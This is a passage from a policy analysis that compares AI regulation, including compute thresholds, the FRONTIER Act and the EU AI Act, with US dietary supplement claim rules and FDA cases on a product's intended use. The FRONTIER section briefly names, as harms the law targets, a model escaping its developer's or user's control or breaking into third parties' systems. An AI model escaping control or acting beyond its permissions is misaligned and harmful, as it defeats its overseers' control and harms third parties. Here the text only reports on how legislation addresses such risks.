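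More compute could even reduce harm. A larger model may be better at detecting when a user who jokes about dying is serious. A compute threshold would then cover the safer of two therapy chatbots and miss the more dangerous one.

Supporters can reply that compute was never meant to measure this kind of harm. They use it to find models that may have rare and very dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before anybody has tested for them. Compute is useful here because it is easy to count and the developer cannot change it by rewriting an advertisement. This is a good defence of compute thresholds, but supporters who make it give up the claim that thresholds could replace a purpose gate for medical products.

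Another option is to test directly for the relevant ability. A regulator could check whether a chatbot, whatever its size, will keep up a therapy-like conversation for an hour. Many models sold for writing software would do so too, so the rule would need an exception for products that reliably refuse to act as therapists. The rule would then closely resemble the EU's ban on nudification systems, which is based on foreseeable outputs and a duty to prevent them.

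### Building just below the line

The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model could stop training at 16.5 trillion tokens and stay below the European threshold, probably with little loss of quality. The Chamber warns of a similar problem if the FDA turns its risk measures into a grid of categories, because makers "may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". It suggests requirements that rise gradually with risk.

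This matters less for the leading developers. They compete on their models' ability, and they would lose customers if they gave up a large share of their computing power to avoid paperwork. Developers with models near the threshold have more to gain from staying below it. The laws also close some obvious loopholes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act adds the computing power used for later substantial modifications to that of the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training in two. It also counts affiliates' spending, which stops a company from hiding its size in subsidiaries.

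A more serious problem is that a fixed threshold becomes both too strict and too lenient as technology improves. It becomes too strict because computation gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost about $3.7 million in five years, and many ordinary companies could cross the threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks made this objection to a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, saying it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

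A fixed computation threshold becomes too lenient as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year. It would then fall below the American thresholds with the same abilities.

Regulators can respond to both problems only if they can both raise and lower thresholds. The July version of FRONTIER let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which would help Sacks's start-ups but do nothing about small models that become dangerous. Its revenue and spending tests serve a similar aim, since its sponsors wanted to spare "smaller innovators" from red tape, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. California's legislators removed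 the state attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a developer. The European Commission has more flexibility because it can change the threshold and designate individual models below it.

### Ordinary harm

The American frontier laws target catastrophes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that SB 53 focuses on outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The July version of FRONTIER required the harm to come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

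A chatbot that misreads blood tests would not meet that definition, however many people it harmed. In the earlier table of uses and harms, its errors seriously harm 50 people a year, each in a separate conversation and without any weapon, crime or escape. The SAFE AI Act goes a little further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That might help a company whose systems a model broke into, but it is less clear that it would help a user who followed bad advice.

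European law defines systemic risk more broadly, to include large-scale effects on public health and fundamental rights. The maker of a very large general chatbot might therefore have to consider what happens when millions of people use it as a therapist. The start-up with the small companion model would not, unless the Commission designated its model. A company that sells a narrow tool for ranking job applicants would not either, because the tool is not a general-purpose model, but the company would still have to comply with the Act's purpose-based rules for high-risk systems.

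Legislators have mostly left these harms to other laws. FRONTIER's July version preserved state rules on how companies deploy and use AI, as well as laws protecting minors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says that the draft behind it would also have left laws on companion chatbots alone. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, has a separate bill on chatbots and children. It would require protective design features and parental settings, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). An adult who confides in the start-up's companion would gain little from either bill. If the start-up promised only wellness benefits, the FDA would probably not examine the companion either.

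## What supplement claim rules changed: labels, products and beliefs

The four positions disagree first about whether a legal test based on a maker's words can change a product or only its packaging. American dietary supplements provide more than thirty years of evidence. Since 1994, companies that sell vitamins, herbs or amino acids have been able to avoid drug regulation largely by wording their claims carefully. Investigators have examined the labels, the research behind them and what buyers believe after reading them.

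### How the 1994 act works

In American law, a product is a drug if its maker intends it to treat, prevent, cure or diagnose a disease. A product other than food is also a drug if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. This second test would cover many herbal capsules, but the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 exempts supplements from it. A supplement's maker may describe how an ingredient affects the body's normal workings, which is called a structure/function claim. But if the label makes a disease claim, the product becomes a drug and generally needs FDA approval before sale.

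Most of the exemption's conditions appear in 21 CFR 101.93, a regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Certain types of statements for dietary supplements*. The maker must have evidence that its claim is truthful and not misleading. It must notify the FDA of the claim no later than 30 days after it starts selling the product. It must also print a disclaimer in bold type, stating that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the maker does not intend the product to "diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". According to the FDA's *Structure/Function Claims*, the disclaimer must include the second statement because claims to do these things are legal only for drugs.

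These conditions make it hard for the FDA to check and challenge claims. The maker keeps the evidence, and the agency cannot compel the maker to hand it over. The notice may arrive after people have started taking the capsules. If the FDA challenges a claim in court, it has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. It also has no complete list of supplements, because makers do not have to submit their products before selling them. By contrast, a European provider that exempts its own AI system from the high-risk tier must at least register it.

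### One capsule, two sets of rules

A company that sells a plant extract capsule with the claim "lowers cholesterol" is selling an unapproved drug. If it changes the claim to "helps maintain cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range", the same capsule at the same dose is a supplement. Many of the customers would probably be the same, because people who worry about their cholesterol have the strongest reason to buy either version.

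The pairs below come from Harrison (2005), a trade magazine column on supplement law; the FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002); and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplements* (2012), a report by the US health department's internal watchdog.

| Subject | Allowed on a supplement | Disease claim |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | "Helps maintain healthy blood sugar levels" | "Lowers blood sugar levels" |
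| Joints | "Helps maintain proper joint function" | "Relieves painful joints" |
| Weight | "curbs appetite to help with weight loss" | "aid weight loss to treat obesity" |
| Immunity | "supports the immune system" | "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" |
| Memory | "mild memory loss associated with aging" | "Alzheimer's disease or senile dementias in the elderly" |

In the first two rows, changing the verb is enough to change the kind of claim. In the immunity row, the verb stays the same and the claims differ in how specific the rest of the phrase is. The FDA explains in its guide that no word is a disease claim in itself, and that even "support" or "maintain" can become one in the wrong context. It also concedes that it may not always be possible to draw "a bright line" between the two kinds of claim.

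Paragraph (g) of the regulation gives ten criteria for recognising a disease claim. The obvious ones are naming a disease or describing its characteristic symptoms. Others cover claims about serious or uncommon conditions linked to natural processes such as ageing. A claim also counts if it says the product belongs to a class such as antibiotics, helps the body fight a disease, or can replace a drug, strengthen its effect or relieve its side effects. The last criterion covers anything else that suggests an effect on a disease.

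Under the remaining criterion, the FDA considers the product's name, formulation, pictures and cited publications as well as the claim itself. It treats the name "CarpalHealth" as an implied claim about carpal tunnel syndrome and, except in unusual cases, a heart symbol as an implied claim about heart disease. The criteria therefore already include some of the reasoning behind objective intent, but apply it mainly to labels and other marketing material.

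The boundary also depends on what counts as a disease. The Tan Sheet's *FDA Narrowed "Disease" Definition Expands Structure/Function Claims* reported in 2000 that the FDA's final rule had returned to an older, narrower definition, which gave makers more claims to choose from. Makers could use these added claims without changing their supplements.

One part of the 1994 act restricts ingredients rather than wording. If the FDA approved a substance as a drug before anyone sold it as a supplement, companies normally cannot use it in supplements, whatever they claim. The FDA can make exceptions, and it proposed its first in November 2026, for the amino acid derivative N-acetylcysteine (Stern (2026), in *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate*). This test is harder to avoid by rewriting a label, but it depends on which industry used a substance first, which has little to do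 with how dangerous the substance is.

### What investigators found on 127 labels

For the 2012 report, the inspector general's staff bought 67 supplements for immune support and 60 for weight loss. They bought 67 of the 127 in shops in New York, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle, and the rest online. They chose products with a variety of claims and did not look for labels that seemed to break the rules. The products carried 378 structure/function claims, a median of three per product.

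Nine products, or 7%, had no disclaimer. Another 26, or 20%, made prohibited disease claims, including claims about HIV, herpes, diabetes and the common cold. One label read "a cure for every ailment". An appendix to the report puts the number of products with disease claims at 28, of which 17 were immune products and 11 were weight-loss products.

Most of the labels therefore used permitted wording, and nearly all had the disclaimer. The act seems to have influenced packaging, but the study cannot measure how much because it has no sample from before 1994.

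Compliance was much worse for the evidence makers kept on file. The investigators asked for the evidence behind 119 of the products and received 1,624 documents covering 72 of them. Only 557, about a third, were studies in humans. The investigators checked these studies against four FDA recommendations: the evidence should bear directly on the claim, fit the claim's meaning, come from high-quality studies, and be considered as a whole. None of the studies met all four.

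This finding is less damning than it sounds. A single study can hardly represent the whole body of evidence, so even an excellent trial might fail that part of the test. The separate results are more informative:

- Only 2% of the human studies tested the actual product. One company supported a claim about green tea extract with a study in which people drank brewed green tea.
- 85% were not randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials with parallel groups, the design the FDA considers best.
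- 49% studied people unlike the expected customers, such as elderly women with diabetes.
- 34% were about diseases.

The last figure is directly relevant to declared purpose. These companies had told the public that their products supported normal functions, but when the government asked for proof, a third of the human studies they sent were about illness. Some companies may have had no better evidence. Even so, a regulator looking for objective intent would want to know why a company needed research on a disease to support a claim unrelated to disease.

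Another 166 documents did not qualify as evidence. They included press releases, links to Wikipedia and a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper.

The notices were no more useful. The FDA could find letters for only 21 of the 127 products, because staff could not search the scanned letters by keyword and the paper copies were filed by date. Of those 21 letters, 17 lacked required information, and 11 contained claims that did not match the label. The agency could therefore produce a complete notice for only four of the 127 products, about 3%.

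### The industry's reply

Trade groups objected that the study was too small to describe the industry. In Nutritional Outlook's *Negative Dietary Supplement Report from the Department of Health and Human Services*, the head of the Natural Products Association compared the study's 127 products with the more than 29,000 on the market. The inspector general had already limited the findings to the products purchased, because investigators could not draw a random sample without a list of all supplements.

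Others complained that the report named no companies, so readers could not tell whether the offenders were large brands or obscure websites. A lawyer quoted in the same article suspected that most of the disease claims came from online sellers without established reputations. Readers cannot check this from the report, because it breaks down the disease claims by type of product but not by where the investigators bought it.

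Steve Mister, who leads the Council for Responsible Nutrition, another trade group, objected to the criticism that companies had sent almost no unfavourable studies. The request was voluntary, and he asked why a company would volunteer evidence against itself. His objection is fair, because the share of human studies that contradicted the claims, 4%, is weak evidence of what the companies knew. But it does not explain why so few of the favourable studies tested the product on sale. If anything, letting companies choose whether to answer and what to send probably made their evidence look better than average.

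Carvajal and Siegner (2012), lawyers at a firm that advises manufacturers, noted in *HHS OIG Reports Take Aim* that their firm had petitioned the FDA in February 2000. The firm argued that the FDA interpreted the duty to send notices more broadly than the act allowed. The agency had not decided the petition more than twelve years later.

The inspector general recommended that the FDA seek legal power to review companies' evidence, improve its filing and check more products on the market. The FDA agreed to the last two. Nutraceuticals World (2012) reported that the Natural Products Association also supported simpler notification and more market checks. The FDA promised only to consider seeking the new power, and warned that the work could strain its resources. The online version of HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplements* records the recommendation to seek that power as closed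 in May 2017 without action.

### What buyers take the words to mean

The difference between "supports" and "treats" protects buyers only if they notice it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplement Labels* (2003) combined a review of 100 labels with interviews and seven focus groups of consumers and health professionals. Nobody in the focus groups could distinguish structure/function claims from health claims, which link an ingredient to a lower risk of disease and need the FDA's permission. The FDA had found much the same in its own nine focus groups.

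Consumers in the focus groups also had more confidence in the claims that nobody had reviewed. These structure/function claims were short and direct, while reviewed claims came with words such as "may" and "suggestive, but not conclusive". Participants said they were likely to ignore the reviewed claims. Focus groups are small and do not show how common a view is, but a later experiment with thousands of people gave similar results.

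In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) showed 4,403 American adults different versions of supplement labels. In the first of two surveys, each person saw one of four labels for fish oil, then said how likely they thought the product was to reduce the risk of various diseases. With few exceptions, large trials have found that fish oil supplements do not prevent heart attacks or strokes.

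| Fish oil label | Thought it likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack |
|---|---|
| No health claim | 53.9% |
| "Supports heart health" | 62.5% |
| "May reduce risk of coronary heart disease" | 60.3% |

The structure/function claim raised the share of people who believed in the benefit by 8.6 percentage points, or roughly one person in twelve. More than half of the people who saw no claim already believed in the benefit, so labels are only one source of such beliefs. Among people who already took fish oil, the wording made no statistically significant difference.

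The second survey used an invented supplement, Viadin H, so that respondents would have no prior knowledge of it. About 40% of people who saw a label about the heart thought the supplement was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20% to 23% of those who saw a label about the brain. The brain labels had a similar effect on beliefs about dementia.

Some of these answers were probably careless, since people also credited the imaginary product with preventing cancer and osteoporosis. Carelessness doesn't explain the gap between the labels, because the researchers assigned the labels at random and beliefs about cancer and osteoporosis did not differ by label. The participants were better educated than the general population, and the surveys did not measure whether anyone would buy the product.

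In the fish oil survey, the label that mentioned heart disease was no more persuasive than the one that avoided it. The vaguer claim did 2.2 points better, a difference small enough to be chance. If purchases follow beliefs, a company loses almost no sales by using the permitted wording, whereas the earlier calculation of what a disclaimer is worth assumed that promising less reduces sales. A stronger disease claim, such as "prevents heart attacks", might have persuaded more people, but the researchers did not test one.

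### Does anyone read the disclaimer?

In 2015 Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of how consumers respond to supplement disclaimers. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises the results. People either did not notice the disclaimer or said it did not change their view of the product. In randomised tests, people who saw a disclaimer differed little from people who did not, and many still believed the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it had not.

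The largest survey in the review, of 3,500 adults, asked whether a government agency such as the FDA must approve herbal and weight-loss products for effectiveness before sale. Among supplement users, who had presumably seen the disclaimer many times, 48.8% wrongly said yes, compared with 45% of non-users.

Some consumers dismissed the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", according to MM+M, a trade magazine on medical marketing. They had a point, because under the 1994 act, printing the disclaimer helps keep the product from being classed as a drug.

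Some evidence favors disclaimers. The inspector general's 2012 report cites academic research in which people who saw no disclaimer were likely to assume that the FDA had reviewed the product. But Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers benefit consumers, and warned that they often have the opposite of the intended effect. An AI developer that adds "not for diagnosis" to a chatbot's answers should not assume that users will take it in.

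*Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice*, a 2026 review, describes a study of weight-loss supplements in which products with the disclaimer made an average of 7.4 claims and products without it made 5.5. The law requires the disclaimer only on products that make certain claims, so one would expect this difference even if disclaimers did not encourage companies to make more claims.

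FDA regulations require the disclaimer on every label panel that carries a structure/function claim. In December 2025, FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) announced that the agency would not enforce this requirement and would probably propose to abolish it, to reduce clutter and cost. The agency admitted that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced the rule. A label must still carry the disclaimer once and link every claim to it, for example with an asterisk.

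Customers had been trying to enforce the requirement through class actions. In May 2026 the industry asked the FDA to confirm the change with a retroactive rule that would override conflicting private lawsuits (Council for Responsible Nutrition's *CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement* (2026)). Science-Based Medicine, a blog that criticises unproven treatments, objected that buyers will easily overlook a single disclaimer.

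That is probably true, but the studies suggest that most buyers overlooked the disclaimer anyway. The loss of private enforcement may matter more. If the FDA does not enforce a condition of the exemption and customers cannot sue over it, companies have little reason to meet it.

### Hidden drugs and new ingredients

Some supplements contain drugs not listed on their labels. *Breaking the gridlock* (2015) reports that companies have sold hundreds of products spiked with pharmaceuticals. In the first three months of 2015, the FDA warned about or recalled more than 30 sexual enhancement products that contained sildenafil, tadalafil or a related drug. In 2014 it recalled slimming products, including Magic Slim and Super Fat Burner, that contained the weight-loss drug sibutramine and a laxative.

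These numbers don't measure how common the practice is, because they depend on which products the FDA chose to test. But they do show the limits of any rule that covers only wording. A seller who hides sildenafil in a herbal capsule is already breaking the law, yet the label can still comply with the rules for structure/function claims. Customers will notice that the product works, just as a chatbot's users discover uses its developer never advertised.

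Even a regulator that used objective intent would have to analyse the capsule to find the drug. The capsule's composition would then be good evidence of its purpose, as with the sildenafil coffee in the FDA's examples, but the purpose would hardly matter once the drug had been found.

Ephedra posed a different problem, because companies sold the herb openly for weight loss and better rules on claims would not have made it safer. The FDA had received reports linking it with heart attacks, strokes and seizures, yet took ten years to remove it from the market. Denham (2011), a commentary in a medical journal, attributes the delay to the agency's lack of power to order a recall.

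The act does require one safety check before sale. Whatever the label claims, a company that uses an ingredient new to the market since 1994 must generally notify the FDA first and provide evidence that the ingredient is reasonably safe. Yet *Assessing Supplement Safety* (Cohen, 2012) found that the FDA had received adequate notices for only 170 new ingredients since 1994, while an estimated 51,000 new supplements had reached the market. Many of those supplements would have used old ingredients, but Cohen had no doubt that companies had reported only a small fraction of the ingredients they should have.

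So the duty to notify the FDA, which did not depend on a product's purpose, failed too. The FDA could not easily find a missing notice when it did not know which products existed. In October 2026 it published final guidance on what these notices should contain, with a more flexible approach to safety evidence and a suggested benchmark of 25 years of safe use (Daniells (2026), in *NDI notifications*). Clearer guidance will help companies that intend to comply.

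### Which failures come from the purpose gate

Some of these problems would remain even if Congress replaced the purpose gate. The table gives a rough judgement of what would help with each.

| Failure | A better test of purpose | Review before sale | More staff and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers read permitted claims as disease claims | Partly | Yes | No |
| Labels carry prohibited disease claims | No | Partly | Yes |
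| Permitted claims lack good evidence | No | Yes | Not without power to demand it |
| The FDA cannot find notices | No | No | Yes |
| Capsules contain hidden drugs | No | Partly | Yes, with laboratory tests |
| Makers skip safety notices for new ingredients | No | The law already requires one | Yes |

Only the first failure clearly comes from the purpose gate. The law treats "supports heart health" as a statement about a normal organ, but many buyers read it as a claim about heart attacks. More enforcement would not close this gap, because the companies are following the rules.

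Assadourian and colleagues propose that statements about the health of an organ might count as health claims, which would need a review of the evidence. This would help with the wording they tested, but companies could switch to vaguer claims. In 2003 the inspector general found the claim "promotes well-being" on ginseng, echinacea, St John's wort and a compound called SAMe, which have quite different uses. Another 31 of the 100 labels gave no purpose. Stricter rules on stated purposes could leave buyers with less information about the same products.

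The weak evidence behind permitted claims is a flaw in the risk tier. Congress could have kept supplements separate from drugs and still required supplement makers to show their evidence on request, as the inspector general later recommended. The FTC, the federal agency that polices advertising, already asks what an advertisement states or implies and whether science supports it. Since 1998 it has settled or won rulings in more than 200 cases about supplements and other health products.

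The American College of Physicians went further in 2026 and called for approval before sale, similar to the system for medicines. Trade groups rejected the idea, with one spokesman saying that supplements "are not prescription drugs" (Stern (2026), in *‘Not prescription drugs’*). Approval would require a lot of staff time. By 2003 the FDA had received notices of almost 12,000 structure/function claims. If we assume, for illustration, that a scientist needed one week to review the evidence for each, the backlog alone would have taken about 250 years of staff time. A right to demand evidence in selected cases is therefore more realistic than approval for every claim.

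Review before sale would not guarantee honest labels either. *Regulatory Compliance of Health Claims on Omega-3 Fatty Acid Food Supplements* examined 97 products in a market where companies must register supplements before selling them. About 11% still broke the rules by attributing an ingredient's benefit to the whole product. A company could also submit a clean sample for approval and then sell spiked capsules.

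A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 proposes a cheaper reform. It would require companies to list every supplement they sell in the United States with the FDA, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Is Your Product Ready to Be Listed?*. Inspectors could then see which products lack notices, and the next inspector general could draw a random sample from the list to estimate how many labels on the whole market make illegal claims. The list would not reveal hidden drugs or change what "supports" means to a buyer.

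## Can regulators prove that a stated purpose is false?

The FDA struggled with supplements partly because it did not know which products existed. When a regulator does find a suspicious product, it can investigate the company and try to prove what the product is really for. American authorities have done this with a sinus device, laughing gas, fake incense, a genetic test, e-cigarettes and a fitness band. They came out ahead in most of these disputes, usually because the company had left evidence that a more careful company would not have.

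### The sinus device that leaked

Acclarent sold small balloons that surgeons inflate to widen blocked sinus openings. The balloons do not work in the ethmoid sinuses, which lie between the eyes, so in January 2006 the company began designing a separate device for those sinuses. According to the First Circuit's appeals ruling in *United States v. Facteau* (2023), the project specification called for a device that would deliver Kenalog, a steroid that reduces inflammation, for 14 days.

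Stratus was a balloon with many tiny holes. Acclarent sized the holes to suit the thickness of Kenalog, so that the steroid would seep out slowly over two weeks.

In August 2006 the company gave the FDA a different purpose, asking it to clear Stratus as a spacer that would hold the sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. The FDA cleared it the following month. But saline is much thinner than Kenalog and ran straight out of the holes, and the balloon held too little of it to help a patient much.

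The FDA had little chance of catching this because it has to judge a device like Stratus by its proposed labelling. The agency may consider the company's other statements and conduct only after clearing the device.

In April 2007 Acclarent asked to change the label so that surgeons could fill the balloon with saline or another "therapeutic agent". The FDA refused in May and told the company that it would need a new clearance before marketing Stratus that way. Acclarent planned to apply, but had to stop one clinical study in December 2007 after the FDA found that the study posed a significant risk to patients. A second study was ended ahead of schedule in July 2009 after reports of adverse events, and the company never applied for the new clearance.

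By then Acclarent had been selling Stratus for a year. At a conference in July 2008, a surgeon from the company's scientific advisory board showed the audience how saline ran out of the device and explained that the holes suited Kenalog, a steroid. At another conference that September, the company divided its booth in two. Staff on the American side neither discussed Kenalog nor demonstrated the device with saline. They sent anyone who asked about the device's uses to the international side, where colleagues explained how to use it with Kenalog.

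New sales representatives learned to ask leading questions so that surgeons would raise the steroid themselves. The FDA's policy is not to use certain replies to unsolicited questions as evidence of a new intended use, and Acclarent's chief executive maintained that the training was designed to comply with that policy. At practice sessions, surgeons filled the balloon with Kenalog or with coffee creamer, which looks similar. Sales representatives testified that they had never marketed the device for use with saline, according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Upholds Acclarent Executives Strict Liability Conviction for Off Label Promotion* (2020). The appeals court found evidence of one doctor who used it with saline, the surgeon from the advisory board, who did so in about 15% of his procedures with the device.

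Stratus earned Acclarent $33.5 million in gross revenue between 2008 and 2011. In March 2010 the company told the FDA that surgeons mostly used the device off-label. In 2015 a grand jury indicted William Facteau, the former chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, the former head of sales. After a thirty-day trial in 2016, a jury convicted both men of distributing an adulterated and misbranded device. The device fell into those categories because it lacked clearance for its actual intended use. The judge later fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000. The First Circuit upheld the convictions and Fabian's fine in December 2023, fifteen years after the first sales.

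### A different purpose, but no proven fraud

The jury acquitted both men of conspiracy and wire fraud. It also found that they had not intended to defraud or mislead anyone, which reduced the ten remaining counts from felonies to misdemeanours. It rejected the prosecutors' argument that the labelling was false or misleading. Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) emphasises these findings in criticising the ruling. The foundation had supported the executives' appeal.

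The misdemeanour does not require dishonesty, so prosecutors only had to show that Stratus was intended for a use the FDA had not cleared. This makes such cases easier to win but limits the punishment. Together the two fines equal about 4.5% of the revenue from Stratus, although the court imposed them on the executives rather than the company.

On appeal, the court rejected Fabian's argument that a jury should consider only what a company tells its customers. It held that intent is "objective" if someone has expressed it in words or conduct, and that employees can express it in an internal document as well as in an advertisement. Prosecutors could therefore use the project specification and a slide presentation that described Stratus as "simply a way to obtain sustained drug delivery".

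Facteau argued that using truthful statements about Stratus against him violated his right to free speech. The trial judge had told jurors that they could treat such statements as evidence of intent but could not convict anyone "based solely on" them. The appeals court approved this instruction. It distinguished the case from *Caronia*, the 2012 decision that companies often cite, because Facteau's prosecutors had also relied on the product's design and on internal communications.

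The executives also argued that "intended use" was too vague to support a criminal conviction. The court replied that "this was not a close case" and that the FDA's letter of May 2007 had given the company notice.

The outcome would be less certain if a company designed a product for an undeclared use but never promoted it for that use. The First Circuit quoted a 1998 tobacco decision, which observed that no court had ever found an intended use without claims by the manufacturer. It also noted that some other courts seem to require evidence of marketing. It left open whether they were right, because Acclarent had promoted Stratus so heavily for use with the steroid that the answer made no difference.

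### Laughing gas and incense

On 9 June 2001, an undercover police officer bought balloons of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) in a Washington stadium car park during a rock concert. Prosecutors charged the sellers with distributing a misbranded prescription drug.

In *United States v. Travia* (2001), people who sold balloons of gas at a concert argued that the gas could not be a drug because they had not labeled or advertised the balloons, and so had made no claim about what the gas was for. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected this argument, writing that at a concert "the environment provided the necessary information between buyer and seller". He thought the missing label might even strengthen the case against the sellers, because it suggested that they meant to supply a mind-altering drug without a prescription. He added that buyers' intentions can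 count as evidence if they are clear enough to reveal what the seller intended.

*Travia* is the best answer to the observation that courts always rely on claims, but it is a modest precedent. A magistrate judge had dismissed the charges because she thought the law did not cover street drug sales. The ruling reinstated the charges without deciding whether anyone was guilty. Proving guilt might not have been hard, since two of the defendants had already come to court to plead guilty.

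The purpose of nitrous oxide is less obvious when a shop sells it in small cartridges for making whipped cream. According to the FDA, its agents searched one such seller's business in Tempe, Arizona, in December 1999 and found boxes of cartridges alongside balloons and "crackers", small devices that release the gas, neither of which a cook needs. A detective posing as a customer had also asked for and received a copy of an invoice. The seller received a 15-month prison sentence.

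Balarama's Enterprises, a company in Visalia, California, listed imitation cocaine as incense in its catalogue. The Justice Department's *Memorandum for the United States in Opposition* (1986) describes how the authorities built their case. In 1983 California obtained an injunction barring the company from selling four anaesthetics often used as cocaine substitutes, but it had little effect. Police then arrested an employee for possessing cocaine and found him with about 2,000 leaflets entitled "Cocaine", each advertising a synthetic substitute. Some of the "incense" had names that suggested cocaine, or a label warning that it "may cause stimulation" if swallowed or inhaled. An FDA agent ordered some of the products, and in 1984 the agency obtained warrants to search the company's premises.

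The company sued to recover what the marshals had seized. The Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *United States v. Storage Spaces Designated Nos. "8" and "49"* (1985), and lawyers still cite the decision for the rule that a court may infer a seller's intent from any relevant source. The Ninth Circuit applied that rule in 2010 when it upheld convictions for misbranding a drug.

The original case decided less than its later use suggests. The appeal was about whether the warrants described the goods precisely enough, and the government needed only probable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law. In January 1987, more than two years after the search, no criminal charges were pending. The government had taken a large quantity of imitation cocaine off the market without having to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the incense was a drug.

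### An openly medical purpose

23andMe sold a kit that let customers send in a saliva sample and receive a report on their genes. Its case is a different test of enforcement because the company hardly hid the kit's purpose. The FDA's *23andMe, Inc* (2013), a warning letter of 22 November, quotes the company's website as offering "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions" and a "first step in prevention".

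The FDA could therefore rely on the company's own claims. It used a test for inherited risk of breast and ovarian cancer to illustrate why accuracy mattered. A false positive might lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, while a false negative might leave a real risk unnoticed. The agency also worried that customers would change their doses of drugs such as warfarin, a blood thinner, because of a wrong result.

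Even so, 23andMe had been selling the kit for more than five years. The FDA had been discussing the rules with the company since July 2009, in more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails. The company applied for clearance of several uses in 2012, but the FDA treated the applications as withdrawn because 23andMe did not supply the information the agency had requested. Meanwhile, the company expanded its list of uses and began advertising on television. The FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing the kit immediately.

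23andMe (2013) replied three days later that it had not met the agency's expectations on "timeline and communication". It did not dispute in that reply that the kit was a medical device. The process eventually led to FDA review, and the company obtained several clearances for genetic health reports.

Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) called 23andMe the only substantial company still selling genetic tests directly to consumers. Yet the FDA took more than four years to send it a warning letter about a purpose that anyone could read on its website. Part of the delay came from the agency's attempts to help 23andMe comply, which were reasonable while the company was cooperating. But customers were making health decisions during those years, and nobody had shown the FDA that the results were accurate.

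### The e-cigarette case

The FDA lost when it tried to treat e-cigarettes as a combination of a drug and a device. Sottera, which sold e-cigarettes under the name NJOY, said it marketed them for "smoking pleasure" and not as a way to stop smoking. In April 2009 the FDA refused to let one of Sottera's shipments into the United States. Sottera joined a lawsuit by another importer, Smoking Everywhere. In *Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the agency to stop blocking the imports. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in December in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010).

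The FDA could plausibly argue that an e-cigarette met the usual definition of a drug, because it is made to deliver nicotine, which affects how the body works. The court did not reject this argument but relied on the Supreme Court's 2000 tobacco decision, which held that Congress had kept ordinary tobacco products outside the FDA's drug and device powers unless the seller claimed a therapeutic benefit. NJOY's nicotine came from tobacco plants, so two of the three judges concluded that the same limit applied to its e-cigarettes.

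Judge Garland agreed with the result but thought that the 2000 decision covered only products that contain tobacco. He pointed out that NJOY's reading, as the company acknowledged, would make a syringe of injectable nicotine a tobacco product. He based his conclusion on the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which covers any product "made or derived from tobacco".

The ruling is therefore weak evidence that companies can avoid a finding of objective intent by saying nothing. The court limited it to tobacco and expressed no opinion on other products that affect the body. The ruling was also preliminary, so the FDA could still have tried to prove that NJOY made therapeutic claims. The agency had gathered little evidence by then, and the trial judge found little to show that Smoking Everywhere knew of many customers using e-cigarettes to treat their addiction, according to the passage reproduced in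 Tobacco Control Laws' *Smoking Everywhere v. Food and Drug Administration*.

Despite the loss, the FDA can still use the 2009 act to restrict how companies make, advertise and sell tobacco products, whether or not they claim any health benefit. To do so, the agency only has to show what the nicotine is made from, which is much easier than showing what the seller wants customers to do with it.

An enforcement action that goes unchallenged in court may count for little in later litigation. In 1987 the FDA told the maker of the Favor Smokeless Cigarette, a tube containing nicotine solution, that it was selling an unapproved drug, even though the company made no therapeutic claims. When the FDA cited the episode in the case 23 years later, the majority gave it little weight, partly because no court had ever ruled on it.

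### The WHOOP dispute

WHOOP makes a wristband that tracks its wearer's sleep, exercise and recovery. In 2025 the company added Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. The wearer first sets it up by taking a reading with an ordinary blood pressure cuff.

WHOOP met the FDA twice in May 2025 and said in a letter on 2 June that the feature was not for diagnosing or treating disease, and that it fell under a legal exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. In a defence quoted in SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company said the feature helped users "understand how your body responds to daily life" and compared it with tracking breathing rate.

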